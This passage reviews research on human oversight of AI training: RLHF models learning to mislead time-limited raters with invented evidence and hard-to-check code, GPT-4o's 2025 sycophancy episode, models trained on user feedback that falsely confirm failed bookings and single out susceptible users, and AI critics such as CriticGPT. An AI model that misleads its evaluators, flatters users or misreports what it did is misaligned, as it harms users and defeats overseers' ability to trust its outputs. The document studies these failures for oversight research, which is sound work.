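For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They didn't have enough ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they observed how people checked programs and designed a reward that imitated those checks. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program received the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This crude reward correlated with the raters' verdicts nearly as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 versus 0.63).

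The reading raters were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and the programming raters were 10 engineering and computer science students with Python experience. All had passed a practice round that removed weak or careless candidates, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They had 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 for each program, and they could run the programs on their own tests. They judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

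In all three settings, training barely changed how often the AI was right. The raters' verdicts changed a lot:

| Setting | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

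Wen and colleagues report in their abstract that the false positive rate rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. These are percentage-point increases, from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 29.6% to 47.9%. The relative increases were about 59% and 62%. They computed the rates only on questions that the AI got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise.

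The reading raters approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers, so a majority vote would probably have approved even more.

A higher false positive rate also means that approval says less about whether an answer is right. If the AI is right a fraction c of the time, and raters approve a fraction t of the right answers and f of the wrong ones, then

share of approved answers that are right = ct / (ct + (1 − c)f)

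Suppose an AI writes 100 programs, 50 of them correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones. With a false positive rate of 30%, they approve 40 correct programs and 15 wrong ones, so 73% of the approved programs are correct. If the false positive rate rises to 48%, they approve 24 wrong programs, and the share falls to 62.5%. But the number of approvals rises from 55 to 64, which looks like an improvement. On a harder task where the AI gets only 20 programs right, the same rise in the false positive rate lowers the correct share of approved programs from 40% to 29%.

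### What the raters missed

Before training, the AI often argued badly for wrong answers in the reading task. It might start by defending one answer and finish by defending the other, or give a quotation that had nothing to do with the question. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence fitted its claims better. In one case, a rater agreed with it because of statistics it had invented about the economic benefits of free access to research. It also picked out real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, and even raters who looked them up found them hard to dismiss.

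In programming, raters often began by looking for code that would crash on unusual inputs. One problem asked whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a line. The untrained AI's program looked up the previous two customers' payments without checking that there were two previous customers, and raters saw the problem right away. The trained AI's program did check this, and although it was also wrong, it passed all five tests its rater wrote.

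The trained AI's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. Raters who couldn't follow the code relied more on their own tests, and the AI had trained on the same sort of simple tests they wrote. For one problem, the untrained AI's program passed 58% of the full set of tests and the trained AI's passed 33%. The rater saw that the untrained AI's program was wrong because its clear structure showed that it missed a condition, but judged the trained AI's program correct.

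The raters don't seem to have put in less effort. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both times. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained AI's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. A few gullible people don't explain the results either, since error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the reading raters and for nine of the ten programmers. With only ten programmers, though, the programming result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

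Wen and colleagues also trained the AI with rewards for correct answers. Its accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, were mainly responsible for the increase. But its arguments on the reading task became less useful, and raters often said they were unsure.

Kirchner and Chen (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found a similar side effect on grade-school math, where training only for correct answers could make solutions harder to check. They then trained "helpful" models to write correct solutions that a small AI checker would accept, and "sneaky" models to write wrong ones that would fool it. As training went on, people with limited time got better at checking the helpful solutions and worse at checking the sneaky ones.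 Training a model to fool even a small AI checker can therefore make its errors harder for people to find.

### How realistic was the training?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on the reading experiment and noticed that their trained AI gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They checked the code and found that it cut each story off after about 480 tokens. GPT-4o classified about 87% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to settle the question. The reward models didn't receive the story at all.

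An AI that can't find the right answer can only improve its score by arguing better, and a judge that can't see the story has little besides the argument to evaluate. Chandna and colleagues gave both the AI and the judge the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the AI reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

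When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the AI learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose. The original result may therefore depend on the older model or on how Wen and colleagues prompted it.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed reward models were part of the design, because real raters also work with limited information. This reply is reasonable for the judge, since some raters don't have time to check the source, but less convincing for the AI. A developer who wanted correct answers wouldn't normally hide most of the story from the model that has to give them. The original paper also didn't mention hiding it.

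The critique also has limits, since Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and used no human raters. Their corrected AI still got 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody has measured whether these errors were more convincing than the ones it made before training. Their objections to the programming task are also milder. The experiment's code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

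At 250 words per minute, a rater can read only about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage (roughly 3,700 words) within the three-minute limit. The reading result is therefore about people who couldn't read most of the evidence, and is weak evidence of what they would miss with an hour. Three minutes isn't absurdly short, though, because Wen and colleagues point out that the users who supply crowdsourced ratings may spend only about a minute on each one. The raters also weren't novices, although the experiment didn't compare them with specialists.

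The experiment is good evidence that an AI trained against a judge with poor access to the facts can learn to persuade people without getting better at the task, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF usually does this. Chandna and colleagues accept that the danger is real, and note that it has already appeared in production systems trained on users' reactions. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives some further support. Its RLHF-trained model got the top rating on more than 80% of its responses, but also made more unverified claims and more misleading statements that were literally true.

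### Does the effect grow with capability?

Wen and colleagues tested only one model size per task, so their results can't show whether more capable AI misleads raters more. Gao and colleagues compared models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that both peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between the reward model's score and the gold score. They had expected the larger model to over-optimize sooner.

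*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found much the same with larger models. An AI verifier checked medical answers against a list of criteria and rewarded them for each criterion it judged them to meet. Early in training, a separate reference panel disagreed with the verifier on about 39% of the newly credited criteria, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points for models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters alike. The panel still rated the larger models' answers as better.

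So larger models don't seem to exploit a fixed judge more in training, at least at these sizes, but their mistakes may be harder to catch to begin with. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), AI verifiers caught a smaller share of wrong answers when the answers came from stronger models. The stronger models made fewer surface errors, such as arithmetic slips, which left the verifiers with fewer easy clues. No model had trained against the verifiers, so this could happen even if RLHF didn't make mistakes more persuasive.

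Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so fewer wrong answers may still get through overall, unless people also give the models much harder tasks. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that even among easy questions, there was no range where people could fully rely on larger, feedback-tuned models.

Some evidence also suggests that oversight can get easier with scale. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth and four co-authors (2026) used a lie detector to decide which answers expensive, trusted raters should review. With a detector that caught 99% of deceptive answers, undetected deception after training was 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. The 99% presumably describes the detector before training, because a detector that still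 caught 99% afterward would leave almost no deception undetected.

The trend was noisier with weaker detectors, and the method worked less well when the detector's training data differed from the AI's. Detectors may also fail on mistakes that nobody planted. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on an AI that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the wrong programs from Wen's experiment.

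## User approval as a training signal: GPT-4o in 2025

The raters in Wen's experiment had very little time to make hard judgments, but feedback can also go wrong in everyday conversation, where most judgments are easy. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users quickly complained that it praised almost anything. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that ChatGPT saw potential in a cafe serving soggy cereal, which a user had proposed to make fun of it.

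Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, which means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a false claim or praising poor work. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what happened.

### How users' clicks entered the reward

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals. These signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

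Unlike the paid raters who compare two answers in ordinary RLHF, a user who gives a thumbs-up sees only one answer, chooses whether to rate it, and is often the person the answer is about. OpenAI says the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it also says that users can favor agreeable answers, and that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

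Here is a made-up example of how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives a flattering answer 2 points less than an honest one, while the thumbs signal gives it 3 points more. If the main signal has 70% of the weight, flattery changes the total reward by 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 3, or −0.5, and training discourages it. With equal weights, the change is +0.5 and training encourages flattery, even though each signal's scores are the same as before.

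OpenAI was cautious about the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked good on its own. OpenAI's short first account from April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says more simply that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times, also report that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight given to conversations users had liked.

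### Why the tests didn't stop it

OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back daily.

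OpenAI says that some expert testers who talked to the model thought it felt "slightly off", but that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a less flattering account, in which the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI followed its metrics rather than the testers' judgment.

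The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The restored version also had this problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the restored version came from one of those updates.

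It's a little surprising that test users liked a model that the public then mocked. Praise may be pleasant at first but tiresome after twenty conversations. The people who complained online may also have been unusual, and many others may have kept enjoying the model. Either way, the users giving a thumbs-up didn't need more expertise to see that a soggy cereal cafe was a bad idea, so making tasks easier to judge wouldn't have fixed the problem.

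### How much do people reward agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause of sycophancy in the data used for RLHF. They had GPT-4 label the answers in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, on 23 features, such as whether they were truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though raters also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

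They also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. This was a hard test, because the sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts and the correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. Human raters also mostly chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

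Bad preferences probably aren't the whole cause. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and some forms of sycophancy then increased.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, returned to the question at Meta with a useful distinction. Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy, so they had an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid as well as how far the answer agreed with it. They compared the answers people preferred with the ones they rejected in three datasets:

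| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Win rate of the more agreeable answer, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of the preference was for agreement with users who were right. For valid factual claims, the gap between "more" and "less" was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, 3 in HH-RLHF and −2 in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that raters generally prefer flattery.

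That seems right, but a small preference can still do damage. RLHF can turn a 60% majority into near-certainty, and 59% is almost as large a majority. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a reward model may also learn to favor agreement itself, even when agreement mostly won for good reasons in its training data.

### What users say about flattering answers

Newer experiments ask people to rate answers about their own lives and opinions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. In the other two, people read a single reply after imagining themselves in a dispute where online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong.

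People rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the AI again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the choice, because the replies said either "you were right" or "you were wrong", and a good adviser would often say neither.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day workweek, with one of the resulting versions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, 82% of its final answers were correct, compared with 60% for an ordinary assistant with no special instructions and 9% for the most sycophantic version.

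People nevertheless gave the objective version an average satisfaction rating of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the model with no special instructions. They also found it less respectful and trusted it less. But the sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one, which was already agreeable. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants similarly preferred neutral or supportive replies to critical ones, but their ratings fell when the replies became openly sycophantic. User approval seems to favor more agreement than honesty would, but only up to a point.

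Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or a colder tone. Cheng and colleagues varied the two separately in one of their experiments. Agreement raised the quality ratings, while a warm, humanlike style had no significant effect. So tone is probably not the whole explanation, at least when people want to hear that they were right in an argument.

### Training that singles out some users

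Training on user approval can go wrong even if users don't prefer agreement on average. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models. In one setting, users wanted encouragement for something harmful to them. In another, they wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed with an error they couldn't see.

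Within a few rounds of training, models that had started out safe learned to encourage the harmful behavior and to say that the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the harmful-behavior setting susceptible, so that only those users rewarded encouragement when they shouldn't have. The AI learned to recognize them from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

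Average approval is nearly useless for catching this. Even if approval among the susceptible 2% of users rose from 0% to 100%, overall approval would rise by only 2 percentage points. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

Fixing the problem was also difficult. Adding safety data to the training data helped little, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. Using an AI to filter out bad conversations stopped the false booking confirmations, but the model being trained then learned to talk users out of booking.

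The simulation shows that training can produce this behavior if some users give such feedback, but not how many real users would. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, the susceptible users had recognizable traits, and Williams and colleagues admit that one of their other settings was unrealistic. Real ratings are messier than simulated ones, and paid raters are harder to target because the AI usually knows nothing about the person who will judge it.

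But chatbots now know more about their users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training. OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. There is no evidence that GPT-4o learned to single out susceptible users.

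### What changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an early trial for volunteers, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing.

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports that its main chat model was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o. On a sycophancy test where lower is better, it scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early measurements on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. In October, OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut undesirable responses by 65–80%, but that figure measures how ChatGPT handles distress and similar problems, which only partly overlap with sycophancy.

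Naveed and Fain's results suggest that a later small model, GPT-5.4-mini, was still quite sycophantic. With no special instructions, it sided with the user's stated view 72–80% of the time on three sets of questions where 50% would be neutral. OpenAI used different tests, so these figures don't contradict the improvement it reported.

Commercial pressure also remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that some users found GPT-5 cold, and that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The message was linked, they wrote, to a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI set out to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported protests from users who preferred it to the newer GPT-5.2. Only about 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but that could be 100,000 people.

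### Deceived or pleased

A rater may approve a bad answer because they don't realize it is bad, or because they like it anyway. One way to tell is to ask whether they would change the rating if they knew the facts. The traveler who gave a thumbs-up for a booking that never happened surely would. Many of Sharma's raters probably would too, as they had no personal stake in the misconceptions and no way to look anything up. These raters need better evidence, such as the booking record, a search engine or an AI critic that points out the error.

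Someone who enjoys hearing that their business idea is brilliant may already suspect that it isn't, so more evidence won't necessarily change what they reward. In such cases, developers need to change what they ask, whom they ask, or how much weight they give the answer. They can ask whether the advice was sound instead of whether the user liked it, and they can ask someone other than the user. In OpenAI's Project Lily, for example, contractors rate replies to other people's requests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data, so that agreement isn't rewarded most where correction is needed.

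OpenAI's April account proposed giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help if people come to regret their thumbs-up, but it depends on how satisfaction is measured. Measuring it by return visits would have favored the sycophantic update, and participants in Cheng's study were more willing to return to the AI that took their side.

Many cases are probably mixtures. Cheng's participants liked agreement, but they also often described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair", so they mistook its agreement for impartial judgment. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw the chatbot but didn't reduce its effect on them. A label might therefore make people's feedback more useful for training while leaving them just as sure that they don't need to apologize to anyone.

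## Splitting tasks and criticizing answers

A rater who misses the flaw in a wrong answer might reject the answer if it came in pieces small enough to check, or if someone pointed out the flaw. OpenAI tested both kinds of help in three experiments between 2021 and 2024. The first split books into passages that raters could judge in minutes, and the other two trained AI critics to find flaws in summaries and computer programs.

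### Judging a summary without reading the book

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarize books that averaged more than 100,000 words. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, and few raters have time to read a novel before comparing two summaries of it. The method was a simple version of the amplification scheme that Christiano and colleagues had proposed, with a fixed program instead of a person to split the task:

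1. The program cuts the book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens each, or a page or two. The AI summarizes each passage in at most 128 tokens.
2. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries in order, and the AI summarizes the joined text. This gives about 20 summaries for the whole book.
3. The program keeps joining up to eight summaries at a time, and the AI keeps summarizing them, until only one summary remains.

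At each step the AI also received summaries of earlier parts of the book, as many as would fit, so that it could follow the story.

Raters first wrote summaries for the AI to imitate, then compared pairs of its summaries for ordinary RLHF. At the lowest level, a rater read the original passage. At higher levels, the rater read only the joined summaries and judged how well each candidate summarized them. For a whole book, that might mean reading three summaries of under 300 words each. If those summaries had the plot wrong, raters were supposed to prefer the candidate that repeated the wrong plot more faithfully. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let raters look things up in the book, but this would have made the raters' task harder, and the models couldn't take in enough text to do the same.

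Raters needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as one subtask took. They needed about 2.5 minutes to read a single passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. At four minutes each, judging all 200 passages of one book would still take about 13 hours, no faster than reading it. The method saves time because raters judge only a small sample of passages from many books and the AI generalizes to the rest.

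To test the result, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two raters read each book in full, wrote their own summaries and then scored the AI's. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got 6 points out of 7, and more than 15% got 5. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too, but the AI's average was far below the human average.

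The experiment didn't measure whether splitting the task made raters' judgments more or less accurate. That would have required comparing the verdicts of raters who saw only the joined summaries with those of people who had read the book. The indirect evidence isn't very encouraging, because summaries of whole books got lower scores than summaries at any single step. Each step could therefore look fairly good to its raters while the errors added up.

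Feedback on the higher levels also didn't seem to help. A model trained only on the openings of books (the first 10 to 13 passages and the one summary that joins them) did about as well on whole books as models trained on every level, and the last of those models was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues couldn't explain this and didn't rule out a bug. One possible reason is that raters agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. The results show that people can train a fairly good book summarizer without reading the books, but they give little evidence that assisted judgments can keep building on each other.

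Splitting the task directly caused some of the errors. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the AI had only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A rater one level up would see a proposal in the summary and have no reason to doubt it. A detail in a mystery novel may look trivial until the last chapter, by which time the summaries have dropped it. A slow buildup of resentment can also disappear if each sign of it is too minor to include in a chapter summary.

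Raters complained most about summaries that mixed up characters, for example by attributing an action to the wrong person. Joining summaries probably made this worse, but long dialogues and ambiguous pronouns also contributed. The AI also had trouble identifying what was important. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out the fact that he became president.

### Training a model to criticize summaries

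Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, gave raters the whole text and a list of possible flaws in an AI's summary of it. Each summary covered one aspect of the text, such as a story's setting. One story was about a king, and its last words revealed that he was a character in the video game Minecraft. The AI's summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and a useful critique pointed out that the summary should have mentioned the game.

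Raters wrote thousands of critiques of AI summaries, and the model learned to imitate those critiques. The same model also learned to write summaries, to predict whether a summary had any flaw, and to predict whether people would find a critique valid and helpful. Training used no reinforcement learning, so it didn't reward the model for critiques that merely persuaded people.

In the main experiment, raters listed as many flaws as they could find in summaries of passages of about 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. Half worked alone. The other half also saw eight critiques from the model, with those it predicted to be most helpful at the top, and could adopt or edit any of them. Some summaries came from the same model, some from people doing their best, and some from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw.

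With help, raters found about 50% more flaws in all three kinds of summary. The results for the AI's summaries and the misleading ones were:

| | Alone | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| AI summaries in which the rater found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of AI summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Misleading summaries in which the rater found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws found per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
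| Share of the reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The last three rows are the most informative because they are based on the judgment of the person who wrote the misleading summary and knew what was wrong with it. The critiques helped raters find more real flaws without much increasing the share of false ones. But raters still missed the hidden flaw more than half the time, even though they had no time limit and the passage takes perhaps 15 minutes to read.

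Most of the extra flaws were minor, and most were omissions. Every summary omits something, so a critic can nearly always find another omission. Raters also found more major and critical flaws, though the increase was smaller.

The critiques had almost no effect on how long raters took. In an earlier round, raters without critiques took 6.27 minutes and found 0.74 flaws. With four critiques they took 5.82 minutes and found 1.06, and with eight they took 6.26 minutes and found 1.31. The task was short, so there wasn't much time to save. Saunders and colleagues also tried supporting each critique with quotations from the text, which saved raters a little under a minute. Highlighting phrases that appeared in both the critique and the text saved nearly as much.

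Saunders and colleagues first used the usual RLHF task of picking the better of two answers. They treated the combined judgment of five unassisted people as correct and checked whether critiques helped a single rater match it. Critiques written by people made raters significantly more accurate. The model's critiques made comparisons faster, but the gain in accuracy was small and within the noise, and the researchers dropped this design because it needed so many ratings. If the five people shared a mistake, a rater who avoided it with the help of a critique would be counted as wrong. Still, the paper's best-known result, a 50% increase in flaws found, comes from a task that the researchers chose because they expected it to show an effect most easily.

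### What a model can detect and what it will state

Larger models wrote better summaries, which people found harder to criticize. The share of summaries in which raters found no flaw was under 15% for the weakest model and over 30% for the strongest. But the models' ability to criticize their own summaries improved faster than the summaries became harder to criticize, so larger models gave a helpful critique of a larger share of their flawed summaries. This is some evidence that AI help with judging will improve along with the AI.

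A critic can also fail by leaving out a flaw that it could have detected. Saunders and colleagues measured this with what we can call the detect-versus-state gap, which compares two ways of choosing between a pair of summaries by the same model:

- To measure detection, the model gives each summary a score for how likely it is to have a flaw, and the summary with the lower score wins.
- To measure what the model states, it writes a critique of each summary. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the summary with the less serious flaw wins.

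People then judge the winners, for example by how often they beat an ordinary summary from the same model. The gap is the detection result minus the critique result. If winners chosen by detection beat ordinary summaries 60% of the time and winners chosen by critique do so 55% of the time, the gap is 5 percentage points. A positive gap means the model's scores contain useful information about quality that its critiques don't convey to people.

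On the summaries, all five models were better at detecting flaws than at criticizing them. Larger models improved at both, but the gap stayed roughly constant. Showing the person eight critiques of each summary instead of one helped, but criticizing still seemed to fall short of detection.

On artificial tasks with exact answers, the gap was positive for logic puzzles but negative for addition and for questions about a reading passage. On most of these tasks it seemed to shrink as models got larger, but it grew on the reading questions. The gap can be negative because a perfect judge discards invalid critiques, which gives the critique method some information that the detection method lacks.

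A positive gap can arise even when the model isn't hiding anything. For example, a detector can succeed by recognizing the style of a careless writer without identifying any particular error. This wouldn't help a rater, who needs to know which sentence is wrong and why. The gap is still a problem for training with critics, because raters can't penalize a flaw that neither they nor the critic can point to.

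### Critics trained on planted bugs

Two years later, OpenAI tried critics on real programming requests from ChatGPT's training data. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT as follows:

1. A contractor edits a program that ChatGPT wrote, adding a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if reviewing someone else's code. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
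2. The contractor compares several AI critiques of the altered program, paying attention to whether each one mentions the bug.
3. RLHF then trains the critic on these ratings.

The planted bug gives contractors a known error to check critiques against. Without a planted bug, contractors agreed less about which critique was better, and critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automatic tests. By a rough extrapolation, an ordinary ChatGPT model would have needed about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to catch as many planted bugs as the specially trained critic.

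For comparison, contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's outputs wrote their own critiques. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors making fewer comments. The contractors also sometimes didn't know the software library a program used, and some bugs were hard to spot.

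People comparing critiques without knowing who wrote them preferred the AI's to the contractors' more than 80% of the time for programs with planted bugs, and 63% of the time for programs with ChatGPT's own mistakes. ChatGPT's mistakes were milder and easier to find than the planted bugs. A human rater had already caught each one, so the test couldn't include mistakes that people usually miss.

CriticGPT's weakness was that it reported problems that were trivial or didn't exist. In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside a certain folder. CriticGPT found a real security hole in how the program checked the folder, but it also objected that the program opened files only for reading, and suggested that this could create vulnerabilities. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. The researchers could adjust this balance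 with a search that generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of comments

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique ranks higher, but if λ is 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, and the long one does. McAleese and colleagues could choose any balance by changing λ, but they didn't know which would make RLHF work best.

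Contractors could also start from CriticGPT's critique and keep, change or delete its comments or add their own. On the programs with ChatGPT's own mistakes, these human-AI teams wrote critiques that were much more thorough than those by contractors alone and about as thorough as those by CriticGPT alone. The teams' critiques included fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's but more than those by unassisted contractors. At the same rate of such problems, the teams were more thorough than CriticGPT alone at any setting.

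So the contractors mainly removed bad comments and less often added their own. People preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted contractors 60% of the time, slightly less than the 63% for CriticGPT alone. The paper doesn't report whether the help saved the contractors any time.

McAleese and colleagues also studied the gap between the flaws a model can detect and the flaws it states. They trained separate detectors to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the best detector was most confidently wrong, CriticGPT still caught the bug about 54% of the time. Detectors can therefore miss flaws that a critic states, so a small measured gap wouldn't prove that a critic states every flaw the model could detect.

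### From more flaws to better verdicts

Finding more flaws probably improves raters' judgments when the flaws were planted in otherwise good work. But raters in RLHF have to give an overall judgment, and finding more flaws can leave that judgment unchanged or make it less accurate.

When a rater compares two answers, a critic that finds three small flaws in each gives the rater six things to read and no reason to prefer either answer. If the critic misses a serious error in one answer but finds three small flaws in the other, it may lead the rater to choose the one with the serious error, even if all three flaws are real.

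False flaws can also make a rater less accurate overall, even if most of the critic's reports are true. Suppose that 80 of 100 programs are right and 20 are wrong. A rater working alone rejects 8 of the wrong programs and 4 of the right ones, so 84 verdicts are correct. With a critic's help, the rater rejects 14 of the wrong programs but also 12 of the right ones, because some invented bugs are convincing. The rater now catches 75% more wrong programs, but only 82 verdicts are correct.

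The critic might still be worth using. In this example, it cuts the false positive rate from 60% to 30% and the share of approved programs that are wrong from 14% to 8%. For training, that could easily outweigh the loss of a few good programs, unless the false alarms follow a pattern. If a critic always objects to a certain good way of encrypting text, the AI being trained will learn to avoid it. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics can remove some human biases while adding consistent new ones.

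Only one experiment in the study, described in an appendix, measured whether raters reached the right verdict. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one right and one wrong, and had 20 minutes to choose the right one without running the code. Giving them critiques of both solutions didn't significantly help. The researchers suspect this was because they had generated a great many solutions to get a convincing pair for each problem, but only one critique per solution. They had also used an early critic without the search. Stronger critics might well have helped.

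Another result seems more favorable at first. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that low.

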